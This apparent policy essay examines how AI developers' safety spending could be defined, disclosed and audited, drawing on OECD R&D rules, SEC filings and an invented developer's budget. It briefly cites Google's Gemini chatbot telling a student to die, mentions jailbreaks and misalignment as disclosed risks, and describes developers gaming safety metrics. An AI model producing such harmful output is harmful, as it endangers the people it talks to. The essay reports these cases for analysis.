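| Data preparation | Collecting, cleaning and labelling data only for an R&D project | Data work that also serves the ordinary business |
| Model engineering | Designing and training the model, usually as experimental development | No specific exclusion, but the five criteria apply |
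| Evaluation | Tests that the research needs and that resolve a relevant uncertainty | Other tests |
| Deployment | Work that resolves a new scientific or technical uncertainty | Work that leaves no such uncertainty to resolve |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Work that starts the whole cycle again | Everything else, by presumption |

The OECD accepts that a company planning an application may need to do genuine R&D to anticipate how it will affect society. This fits the Frascati Manual, which covers the social sciences as well as engineering.

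The rule on data preparation is stricter. Suppose a hospital pays to label 50,000 scans to train an experimental model, and its doctors also use the labels to treat patients. The hospital should leave out any costs it can identify as serving patient care. If an outside firm does the labelling by a routine method, the hospital can count the fee as a research cost, but the firm has done no R&D of its own.

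Many practitioners describe model engineering as research. In most cases, the OECD considers it experimental development at best, because teams usually take a model from an existing library and apply it to their own data. An exception is a separate project devoted to studying the features of models. This reasoning is less suited to a frontier developer, whose engineers may be designing a kind of model that no library contains, than to a retailer predicting its sales.

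### When an evaluation counts

During evaluation, a team tests the model on data that was not used to train it. Specialists look for errors in its predictions, and staff check how it handles unusual inputs and whether it meets legal and ethical requirements. The OECD compares this stage to phase 3 of a clinical trial.

The Frascati Manual counts clinical trials up to phase 3 as R&D by convention, but the OECD's experts did not extend the convention to machine learning. In their draft, an evaluation counts only if the R&D part of the project needs it, and whether it counts also depends on what kind of uncertainty it resolves. A company that reasons from clinical trials might therefore wrongly count every evaluation.

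HMRC's guidance on ordinary software, which the experts summarise, is more concrete. Testing counts as R&D if its results are meant to feed back into development, but not if the company has already resolved the technical uncertainty and only wants to confirm that the product works.

The Australian government has published an invented example in which a company advises farmers on irrigation. The company wants to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data, but experts can't tell it in advance which variables will work. It trains a model on different combinations of variables and tests the accuracy of each. The tests are part of the experiment because the company uses their results to decide what to try next.

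If the company then chooses a model and tests it once more to reassure a large customer, that test would not count as research, even if the staff, data and computers were the same as before. An outsider who saw only the computing logs could not tell it from the earlier testing.

If the final check unexpectedly reveals that the model fails on clay soils, the company has to go back to research. The new work on clay soils would count as R&D, like "feedback" R&D in factories, but the check itself would not, because the company ran it only for confirmation.

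When a company fills in its survey or tax return at the end of the year, it already knows which tests led somewhere and could easily describe all of them as experiments. The Australian guidance therefore expects companies to record their decisions, activities and spending as the project proceeds. A note written before a test, stating what the team doesn't know and what it will do with the result, is much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

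The OECD's test relies on a company's own account of why it ran each evaluation. A convention of counting all evaluation before a product's release, as the OECD counts the early phases of clinical trials, would be easier to check but less fair in principle. A regulator decides when a medicine may go on sale, whereas a software company sets its own release dates and may release a new version every week. The company could therefore make more of its testing count as R&D by calling a finished product experimental.

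### After release

The OECD compares deployment to phase 4 of a clinical trial. Whether either counts as research depends on what uncertainty the work resolves. Installing a model on a customer's machines and checking that it runs fast enough would rarely qualify. A company might have a better case if its engineers could not explain how the model behaved with real users.

Monitoring and maintenance are the activities most strongly presumed not to be R&D. A bank that monitors its fraud detection model and retrains it monthly on recent transactions is doing maintenance, however much fraud the model prevents. The exception is when a company has to redo the whole machine learning cycle, for example because criminals have changed their methods so much that the old type of model no longer works.

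The OECD says that companies should assess the development of new AI systems for automated monitoring as separate projects. The bank could therefore count the work of creating a new way to detect a failing model, if that work met the five criteria, but not the cost of running the detector afterwards. For AI safety, the same rule would separate research on new safeguards from the computing used to run them.

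The OECD draft's exception for redoing the whole cycle looks too narrow. A team may face a hard scientific problem in one part of a model and leave the rest unchanged. The draft, read literally, would exclude that work, although it might be more novel than a complete rebuild by familiar methods. HMRC's guidance on ordinary software would let a company count the work if the new problem required R&D to begin again.

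### When automation makes the work routine

The OECD also warns that automation could make the stages of machine learning routine and call into question whether companies should record such projects as R&D. Choosing a model's settings once took a specialist weeks of trial and error. If a standard tool now does it overnight with predictable results, the work no longer resolves much uncertainty.

A related problem arises when companies build models they could have bought. Some do so to avoid depending on outside suppliers, which can be a good business reason. But the OECD notes that a model equivalent to one already on the market may fail the novelty test, no matter how much it cost to build.

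Automation alone should not disqualify a project as research. A laboratory that uses robots to test thousands of chemicals may still not know which one will work, and neither may a company that uses a program to try thousands of model designs in search of something nobody has built. The test should be whether a competent specialist could have predicted the outcome, regardless of whether employees run the experiment themselves.

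The requirement for creativity is harder to satisfy. A company may struggle to say which researcher contributed the ideas if software proposed the hypothesis, wrote the code and analysed the results. Statisticians could count choosing the problem as the researcher's contribution. If they instead classified the work as routine, the company's reported R&D could fall even as it made more discoveries.

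## 2023 to 2026: proposals to apply these models to AI companies

The OECD's guidance helps companies classify their machine learning work in statistical surveys, but their answers stay confidential. Since 2023, several groups have proposed ways for AI companies to report to the public, mostly by borrowing from accounting, securities or sustainability rules. These groups have made more progress on persuading or forcing companies to report than on deciding what counts as safety work.

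### O'Reilly's case for starting with existing measures

In June 2023 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that AI regulation should begin with disclosure. He wanted regulators to formalise the methods developers already used to measure and control their systems, then require developers to report on them. Developers would agree on operating metrics, report them regularly to regulators and the public, and revise them as practice improved.

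In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) explains the historical model he had in mind. After the stock market crash of 1929, American accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" to bring order to company reports. They standardised methods that businesses had already developed over centuries to manage their own money. Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required companies that sold shares to the public to register and to report truthfully in a standard format. Congress left the details to the accountants, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit body, has written them since 1973.

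O'Reilly hopes for a similar set of "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". He expects private auditors with privileged access to companies' records to do much of the checking, while investors study whatever companies publish. Auditors might see some metrics that companies would withhold from the public as trade secrets.

In 2024 O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, to collect good practice from developers. A year later the project said it had made little progress at first because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. By then it had become more interested in the logs and monitoring dashboards that technology companies already keep, which regulators and outsiders could use as an audit trail.

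This approach helps with adoption, since a company can report a figure it already calculates at little expense. It also helps with assurance, because auditors would work from records made at the time. But it doesn't settle what counts as safety work. Businesses had counted their cash and debts for centuries before anyone standardised accounts, but few AI developers have needed to separate safety from capabilities for their own purposes. They could object to any category they don't already use, as Amazon did when the SEC asked for its R&D spending.

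### An AI item on Form 8-K and a section in Form 10-K

By October 2025 the project had turned to securities law. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) modelled their proposal on the SEC's cybersecurity rule, which they judged more successful than the evidence on its filings supports. They wanted the SEC to first issue guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, then add an item on AI incidents to Form 8-K.

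They define an AI incident as a development that arises from the use of AI and meaningfully affects the business. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Companies would have to report a model change or failure only if it meaningfully affected their operations, customers, compliance or finances.

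Strauss and his colleagues also list warning signs that should make a company's lawyers consider a filing. These include an unusual rise in harmful outputs or in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But a warning sign doesn't by itself make an incident material. A developer might find that its model gives harmful answers twice as often as before, discuss the problem with its lawyers and file nothing because the business hasn't suffered.

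Each company would describe, in a new section of its annual Form 10-K, how it uses AI, who oversees it and how it tests and monitors its systems. It would also name the outside models, data sources and cloud providers it relies on. Standard electronic tags would let analysts compare companies.

To show the need for these rules, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, cloud contracts and financial results. Safety and guardrails rarely appeared. A small OpenAI model classified the tone of the filings that had enough text as positive in 4,952 cases, negative in 1,367 and neutral in 1,121.

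Companies reported most AI-related effects under the miscellaneous Item 8.01, which suggested to the researchers that companies were unsure where to put them. The largest technology companies made very few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta, 11 from Nvidia, 10 from Microsoft and nine from Alphabet. A large company can go a long time without an event it considers worth a Form 8-K, which is one reason to want an annual section too.

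The study describes what companies chose to announce, so it is weak evidence of what they left out. Companies often use Form 8-K to publicise deals and results, so a positive tone is unsurprising. The study also had no separate list of AI failures to compare with the filings.

Of all the proposals, this one deals most directly with adoption, because disclosure would be mandatory for listed companies. The SEC's power to punish false statements offers some assurance, but the proposal includes no independent check. Its boundary rule covers incidents but not safety spending. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SEC has so far declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI and relies on the general materiality test.

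### Which developers are now public companies

When Strauss and his colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and filed neither form. The researchers blamed the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for large companies to stay private. Companies generally had to register with the SEC once they had 500 shareholders of record. The act raised that threshold to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. Investors can also pool their money in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares, which counts as one shareholder.

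Suppose a developer has 1,500 wealthy shareholders and four such vehicles with 300 wealthy investors each. Under the act, it has 1,504 shareholders and can remain private. If the SEC counted the investors behind each vehicle, as Strauss and his colleagues propose, the total would be 2,700 and the developer would have to register. The proposal would also narrow the exemption for employees and limit how much a company could raise privately, for example to $1 billion over its lifetime.

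Anthropic has since gone public without any change in the law. It filed confidentially on June 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June but said it had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. By late October, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027. A third developer, xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

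The proposed items would now cover Anthropic but not yet OpenAI. A confidential filing gives the public no information about a company's risks, and OpenAI could still stay private.

Anthropic's prospectus is also an early example of what a developer tells investors when no AI-specific rule applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's judgement, but it suggests that a filing can list many risks, as Anthropic's does, and still treat the largest of them lightly.

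Strauss and his colleagues expect investors to reward good governance with cheaper capital and punish bad risk management. Investors have less influence at Anthropic than that implies. According to the company's prospectus, the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who learned of a cut in safety work could sell, but they couldn't outvote the founders.

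### Partnership on AI's additions to existing standards

Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July for companies to test, is meant to help them cover AI in reports they already prepare under the ISSB, SASB, European or GRI standards, none of which has a topic on AI. The draft creates no new standard or duty, and its four parts closely follow the headings of IFRS S1.

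| Part | What a company would describe |
|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees AI, what expertise it has, and whether executives' performance reviews reflect AI outcomes |
| Strategy | How AI affects the business and its finances, and how the company's use of AI affects workers, human rights and the environment |
| Management of impacts, risks and opportunities | How the company finds and ranks them, what it does about them and what resources it uses |
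| Metrics and targets | How it tracks whether its approach works, which measures it uses and what goals it has set |

The draft has no materiality test of its own, so a company uses whichever test applies to the report it is writing. For an SEC filing, it would consider what matters to investors, and for a European sustainability statement, what matters to both investors and the public. It should leave out anything immaterial, even if the draft suggests disclosing it. Two developers with identical safety programmes could therefore disclose different things if they report under different laws.

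The draft comes closest to requesting a figure for safety effort in its third part, which says companies should consider describing "the resources (people, budget, and time) allocated to assess, manage, and disclose" AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities. It doesn't specify a unit, explain how to divide the cost of joint work, or mention computing separately. Opportunities include anything about AI that could improve the company's cash flow, so a developer could count staff who look for new markets together with those who test models for dangerous behaviour. It could also count the people who write the disclosure.

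The draft also leaves metrics to companies' judgement because, according to Partnership on AI, metrics for AI are at an early stage and many effects are hard to quantify. It suggests measures of revenue and operating costs, model performance, safety and incidents, audit results, jobs and human rights, but unlike SASB, it gives no method for calculating them.

Under one question in the draft, companies should consider how they calculate the return on responsible AI, for example in costs avoided or revenue protected. A developer would need to know what it spent to calculate this return, although the draft doesn't call for publishing that figure.

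Partnership on AI mainly addresses adoption. A company can add a few paragraphs to an existing report at little cost, and they will have the same legal force and outside checks as the rest of the report. But an assurance practitioner checking a safety budget would still have no criteria for what belongs in it.

### Hiroshima reports and the new laws

Developers have already tried a common questionnaire. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed through the Hiroshima Process on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code. Those that pledged to take part included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT.

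In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reviewers found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. The questions were open-ended, so one company could describe a policy where another described a test. Nobody outside the organisations checked the answers.

Version 2.0, which came out in May 2026, should make the reports easier to compare. It has structured questions, with separate ones for companies that build models, build applications or use them, and it also covers AI agents and systemic risks. However, Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could complete the questionnaire without naming any risk it faces or saying which safeguard addresses which risk.

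The Hiroshima framework has attracted several leading developers, but it offers no assurance, and it would need a boundary rule before it could produce a comparable figure for safety effort. The framework does give the OECD a forum to negotiate such a rule, as the OECD did for the Frascati Manual.

Recent laws require more of frontier developers, but none makes them report how much they spend on safety. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and publish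 summaries where needed to manage the risks. They also promise to give the teams responsible for those risks enough staff, money and computing, but don't have to publish the amounts. California and the EU both require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports aren't public.

### What large companies disclose now

Strauss and his colleagues had no independent list of AI failures. Allmendinger and colleagues used three public databases to compile one, which covered 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They compared it with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved.

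The study assigned each incident to one of 24 types of risk. It then checked whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk before the incident, and whether the company's next regular filing warned about it or reported the incident. Language models did most of the classification and agreed closely with a human on samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after.

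| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had already warned of that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, but no filing mentioned a matching AI risk.

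The contrast between kinds of harm also appears within individual companies, so it doesn't only reflect which companies were involved. The 50 percent figure is less reliable. A general warning could count as a match even if it said nothing about the product that failed. But the search covered only passages that mentioned AI, so warnings about search rankings or product defects in ordinary language would not count. Disclosure has also improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

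Companies rarely went beyond general warnings, and they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Allmendinger and his colleagues suggest that an incident item on Form 8-K could narrow the gap. That seems optimistic if the item depends on harm to the company's business, because the Turkish news sites' losses would still not qualify. The problem is worse for very large companies, because a harm has to be very expensive to matter to their shareholders. Anthropic, for example, was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

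The researchers also suggest that public authorities make companies pay for these harms, for example through fines. The harms would then become financially material, and companies would have to disclose them under existing securities disclosure rules. However, a government would first have to identify the harms, which is partly what disclosure is supposed to help with.

Saeri and his colleagues looked beyond SEC filings and the United States. They read 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from each. They recorded whether each company acknowledged any of the same 24 types of risk. Of the 100 largest, 32 percent acknowledged none. The researchers estimated that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

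Most of these companies don't build general-purpose models, so their silence is less troubling than a frontier developer's would be. But of the 13 among the 100 largest that do, eleven acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only two the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, a risk that a panel of 272 experts had ranked among the most severe.

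Neither study covers OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies were private during the period studied. This omission is serious because Allmendinger and his colleagues found that OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Also, whether a company acknowledges a risk may not show whether it is managing that risk well.

Saeri and colleagues propose a three-tier system to make companies' reports on AI risk comparable. All large companies would report on a few common risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each company would add the risks its industry is vulnerable to, such as fraud in banking, and then the risks it is responsible for because of its role. A bank that deploys AI agents, for instance, would also report on what can go wrong when several agents interact. Companies would state which safeguards address which risks. Now, 71 of the 100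 largest companies report some safeguard, but they rarely connect it to a particular risk.

This system would determine which risks a company has to discuss, and its published list of safeguards would give an assurance practitioner a definite list to check. A developer could also estimate its safety spending by putting a cost beside each safeguard, but it would still need a rule for how much of its joint work to count. The system leaves adoption to regulators and investors.

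## One developer's safety spending counted under four sets of rules

None of the proposals for AI companies includes a rule for dividing joint work, so a developer publishing a figure for its safety effort would have to borrow a rule from elsewhere. An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. In it, a developer spends $1,000 million in a year.

| Activity | $ million |
|---|---|
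| Alignment and interpretability research | 40 |
| New evaluation methods | 10 |
| Standard tests before release | 20 |
| Training from human preferences | 120 |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | 60 |
| Security of model weights | 50 |
| Other research | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 |

Alignment research aims to make models act as people intend, and interpretability research studies how models work internally. In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they preferred. This is joint work because it makes the model both more useful and less harmful. A thief who copied a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run the model without its safeguards.

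### Counting research by its main aim

Under the Frascati criteria, alignment and interpretability work counts as research because it aims to produce new knowledge. Developing new evaluation methods counts for the same reason. Running the standard tests doesn't, because the developer uses them only to confirm that a finished model is ready for release.

Spending on filters and security may or may not count as research, depending on what the staff do. The OECD counts a study of how and why spammers operate as applied research if it looks for ways to reduce spam. A developer could similarly count a study of how criminals misuse its models. The OECD also counts original security techniques but excludes standard encryption and security checks. In this example, the developer only runs existing filters and applies known security methods, so none of the $110 million counts as research.

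Preference training counts as research if the developer is trying methods whose results it can't predict. Adding the $120 million spent on it and the $700 million spent on other research brings the total to $870 million.

The developer then has to decide which of this research is for safety, which the five criteria don't cover. It can borrow the version of the primary-objective test that governments use to sort their research budgets. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) gives the example of a defence ministry that funds research on fuel cells to power military equipment in remote places. The research is about energy, but it counts as defence because that is the ministry's purpose. If a government funds an aircraft mainly for military reasons, the whole project goes under defence, even if the government also hopes for exports and civilian uses.

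If the developer's main aim in preference training is a product that people will pay for, the whole $120 million counts as research for another purpose. Safety research is then $40 million plus $10 million, or $50 million out of $870 million, which is 5.7 percent. This isn't comparable to the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026, because Anthropic measured compute, not spending.

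If the developer instead states that its main aim is to make the model less harmful, safety research rises to $170 million, or 19.5 percent, even though the staff, data and computers are the same. No other plausible change in assumptions has nearly as large an effect.

| Assumption | Safety research / all research ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original classification | 50 / 870 | 5.7% |
| Preference training is routine, so it isn't research | 50 / 750 | 6.7% |
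| $200 million of the other research is routine engineering | 50 / 670 | 7.5% |
| Standard tests feed back into research | 70 / 890 | 7.9% |
| The main aim of preference training is safety | 170 / 870 | 19.5% |

In two of these rows, the share rises only because the developer counts less of its other work as research. A statistician might well question the $870 million research total, because it is 87 percent of the developer's budget and the OECD lists very low spending on innovation other than R&D as a possible sign of misreporting. But a developer that claims tax relief on the same research would have a reason to keep the total high.

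The test works better for governments than it would for a developer. A government's budget records what the funder wanted, which the laboratory doing the work may not know. A developer is both funder and laboratory, so an outsider has no separate statement of purpose to check. Recording secondary aims as well would partly address this, and the OECD suggests that doing so can help analysts test how sensitive their results are. The developer would publish 5.7 percent and add that another 13.8 percent of its research has safety as a secondary aim.

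### Counting what safety adds to the bill

The Frascati Manual's additional-cost rule, used for cases such as experimental icebreakers, avoids assigning all of a joint cost to one purpose. To extend the rule to safety, the developer compares itself with an imaginary company that sells the same models but takes no special care to prevent harm. Safety spending is whatever the developer spends beyond what that company would, whether or not it is research.

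| Activity | Total cost ($ million) | Additional cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 40 | 40 |
| New evaluation methods | 10 | 10 |
| Standard tests | 20 | 20 |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | 60 | 60 |
| Preference training | 120 | 30 |
| Security | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 300 | 175 |

The result is 17.5 percent of all spending. Most of the increase over the Frascati count comes from routine tests and monitoring, which add $80 million. Preference training and security together add $45 million.

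The last two amounts are assumptions. The $30 million might cover writing dangerous requests and paying people to judge how the model handles them. The $15 million might cover defences against foreign intelligence services, beyond what any company would spend to protect its product from competitors.

The total depends most on the estimate for preference training. If making the model less harmful added nothing to the cost of that training, the total would be 14.5 percent of spending, and if it accounted for the whole cost, the total would be 26.5 percent. Varying the security estimate in the same way changes the total less, from 16 to 21 percent.

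Accounting records might not narrow the range much. If a quarter of the training examples concern harm, an accountant could assign a quarter of the cost, $30 million, to safety. But this proportional share may differ from the additional cost of including those examples. Removing them might hardly reduce the computing bill, or it might save more than a quarter of the cost if they need expensive specialists.

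Counting all of the monitoring also makes the total too high, because even a company indifferent to harm would block some fraud and spam to save money. If that company would spend half as much on monitoring as the real developer, the total falls to 14.5 percent.

The choice of imaginary company can also change the figure from year to year. If a new law required every developer to run the standard tests, the imaginary company would have to run them too. On a strict reading, the $20 million would no longer be additional, and the developer's figure would fall to 15.5 percent even though it was running the same tests. A standard would therefore have to specify the imaginary company in some detail, including whether it obeys safety laws.

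### Reporting three lines instead of one

The developer could avoid estimating additional costs by borrowing the idea of scopes from carbon accounting and reporting different kinds of work separately.

| Line | What it includes | $ million | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated work | Alignment and interpretability research, new evaluation methods, standard tests | 70 | 7% |
| Operations and security | Filters, monitoring, protection of weights | 110 | 11% |
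| Joint work | Preference training | 120 | 12% |

The developer reports the full cost on each line and deducts nothing for the work's commercial value. The $120 million for preference training is the amount the developer spent on work that had safety as one of its purposes, not an estimate of the work's value to safety.

Readers can then choose the line relevant to their question. A researcher interested in progress on alignment would look at dedicated work, while an insurer worried about stolen weights would look at operations and security. The dedicated line combines $20 million of routine tests with $50 million of research, so a reader who wanted the Frascati figure would need the tests shown separately.

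Each dollar appears in only one line, so the lines can be added together. Not every published breakdown allows this. For example, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its R&D compute in the week when safety work used about 6 percent. AI agents may have done some of the safety work, so the two shares could overlap.

Adding the three lines gives 30 percent. This is at best an upper limit, because it counts all spending on preference training and security as safety spending, but a marketing department would probably rather advertise it than 7 percent.

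The joint line is the easiest to inflate, because almost any research that makes a model more reliable also makes it somewhat safer. If the developer moved $100 million of other research into it, joint work would rise from 12 to 22 percent of spending. Dedicated work would stay at 7 percent, so a careful reader could see where the increase came from. The total therefore depends more on the rule for counting projects as joint than on any other assumption.

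### What investors would receive

Under financial materiality, the developer might not have to publish any of these percentages. Its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors care about the chance of a serious accident, new regulation and lawsuits, but that the exact cost of safety research wouldn't change their view of the shares. The company would then have to describe its risks to investors, but not disclose what it spends on safety.

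The developer might still have to publish its total R&D expense under US accounting rules. The OECD considers the US list of what counts as R&D highly comparable to its own. Investors might therefore see a total close to the $870 million, but not the $50 million within it.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The invented developer could publish the same warning whether it spent 1 percent or 20 percent of its research budget on safety.

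A company also has a lot of freedom over tone, which Mowshowitz complained about when discussing the same prospectus, and an auditor can't judge tone by checking invoices.

The most important assumption here is about whether investors care about the safety budget, which the company can influence by what it says elsewhere. Suppose the developer uses the 19.5 percent figure to advertise that nearly a fifth of its research is on safety. If that claim helps sell shares, the classification of preference training could itself become material. The company might then have to explain how it reached the number or risk a lawsuit for misleading investors.

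### Choosing and gaming a method

| Method | Result | Best suited to | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frascati criteria and main aim | 5.7% of research | Tracking research on safety, including national totals | Restate the main aim of joint work |
| Additional cost | 17.5% of spending | Estimating the financial burden of safety | Imagine a more careless company for comparison |
| Three lines | 7%, 11% and 12% of spending | Comparing companies when readers want different things | Move ordinary research into joint work and advertise the sum |
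| Financial materiality | A description, perhaps with no figure | Warning investors about risks to the business | Write general warnings that would fit any budget |

The choice of counting rule could determine whether a developer met a government minimum for safety spending. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. Suppose a law instead required developers to devote 10 percent of all their spending to safety but did not specify how to count it. This developer would fall short under the Frascati criteria, which count $50 million of safety research, or 5 percent of its spending. It would pass under the additional-cost rule, which gives 17.5 percent. It could also pass under the Frascati criteria by restating the aim of its preference training, which would raise its share to 17 percent.

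Gan's model gives a reason to treat joint work separately in such a law. In the model, committing a fixed share of compute to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI systems more capable, as preference training may well do. A minimum that applied only to dedicated work would avoid this problem, although the developer could still try to relabel other projects as dedicated.

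Detailed records would make relabelling harder. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the computing time each job uses, along with details such as its type, model and data, before classifying it. They argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error would be small compared with the 66 percent that capabilities research takes in one of their examples, but serious for the $50 million of safety research here, which takes only 5 percent of the developer's resources.

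A real cut in safety work shows why consistent classification matters. Suppose the developer halves its spending on alignment and interpretability research to $20 million the next year and moves the savings to other research. The Frascati figure falls from 5.7 to 3.4 percent, a drop that readers would notice. The additional-cost figure falls only from 17.5 to 15.5 percent, because monitoring and other routine work make up much of it. In the three-line report, dedicated work falls from 7 to 5 percent.

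But if the developer also reclassifies preference training as safety research that year, its Frascati figure rises from 5.7 to 17.2 percent, even though it has cut the research that most clearly belongs in that figure. Under a rule like the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's on base years, the developer would have to recalculate the earlier year's figure using the new classification. That would give 19.5 percent, and readers would see that the share had fallen.

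## Where the comparison with AI safety fails

A standard could settle most of the disagreement over the invented developer's figures by choosing one method and defining its terms. But AI safety differs from research, carbon and cyberattacks in ways that choosing a method may not fix.

### Adding up unlike things

Carbon accountants can add a lorry's emissions to a furnace's because each tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect. They convert other gases by how much each warms the atmosphere over a century, so a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nobody has a similar rate for converting hours spent testing a model into hours spent protecting its weights. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that a total for safety effort would be meaningless, since two developers with equal totals might have done almost entirely different work.

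R&D, like AI safety, has no physical unit. Statisticians add the cost of a cancer trial to the cost of developing a jet engine, and governments have found the totals useful for decades. The rate for converting methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent is also partly a convention, because it would be about 80 if scientists measured warming over 20 years instead of the usual 100.

This reply is enough to justify counting safety effort in money. But a tonne of emissions measures the cause of the harm, while a dollar spent on safety measures only an attempt to prevent harm. Practitioners can also check reported emissions against fuel purchases, but safety spending has no equivalent check. Carbon accounting is therefore useful for deciding how to draw boundaries between companies, but a poor guide to how easily anyone could verify the safety spending they report.

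### When safety work makes models more capable

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whichever company reports it, but a project that a developer labels as safety might reduce danger, have no effect on it, or increase it by helping the company build a stronger model sooner. Preference training, for example, also made models much better products, and the revenue helped pay for the next generation. If faster progress is dangerous, a total for safety effort could include spending that increased the danger.

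Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a similar problem in safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

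They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
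|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user seems to want | −66.8% |
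| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the first three tests in the table ranked models much as another capability test would. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those just by training a larger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

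The choice of formula alone can cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 70 percent confident in every answer and gets 70 percent right, while another is 95 percent confident and gets 95 percent right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

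These results don't show that safety work speeds up capabilities, because the study compared different finished models, not the same model with and without a safety project. A safety benefit can also be real even if it comes with greater capability and no separate safety work. For example, a patient is safer with a model that gives fewer false medical answers. Some of the high correlations are also unsurprising. The study treated GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as a safety benchmark because GPQA's creators wanted it for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but a model's accuracy on those questions doesn't measure how well people can supervise it.

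The 2026 proposals by Dean and Larsen and by Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capabilities work, but that rule doesn't establish how much any particular project contributes to safety or to capabilities.

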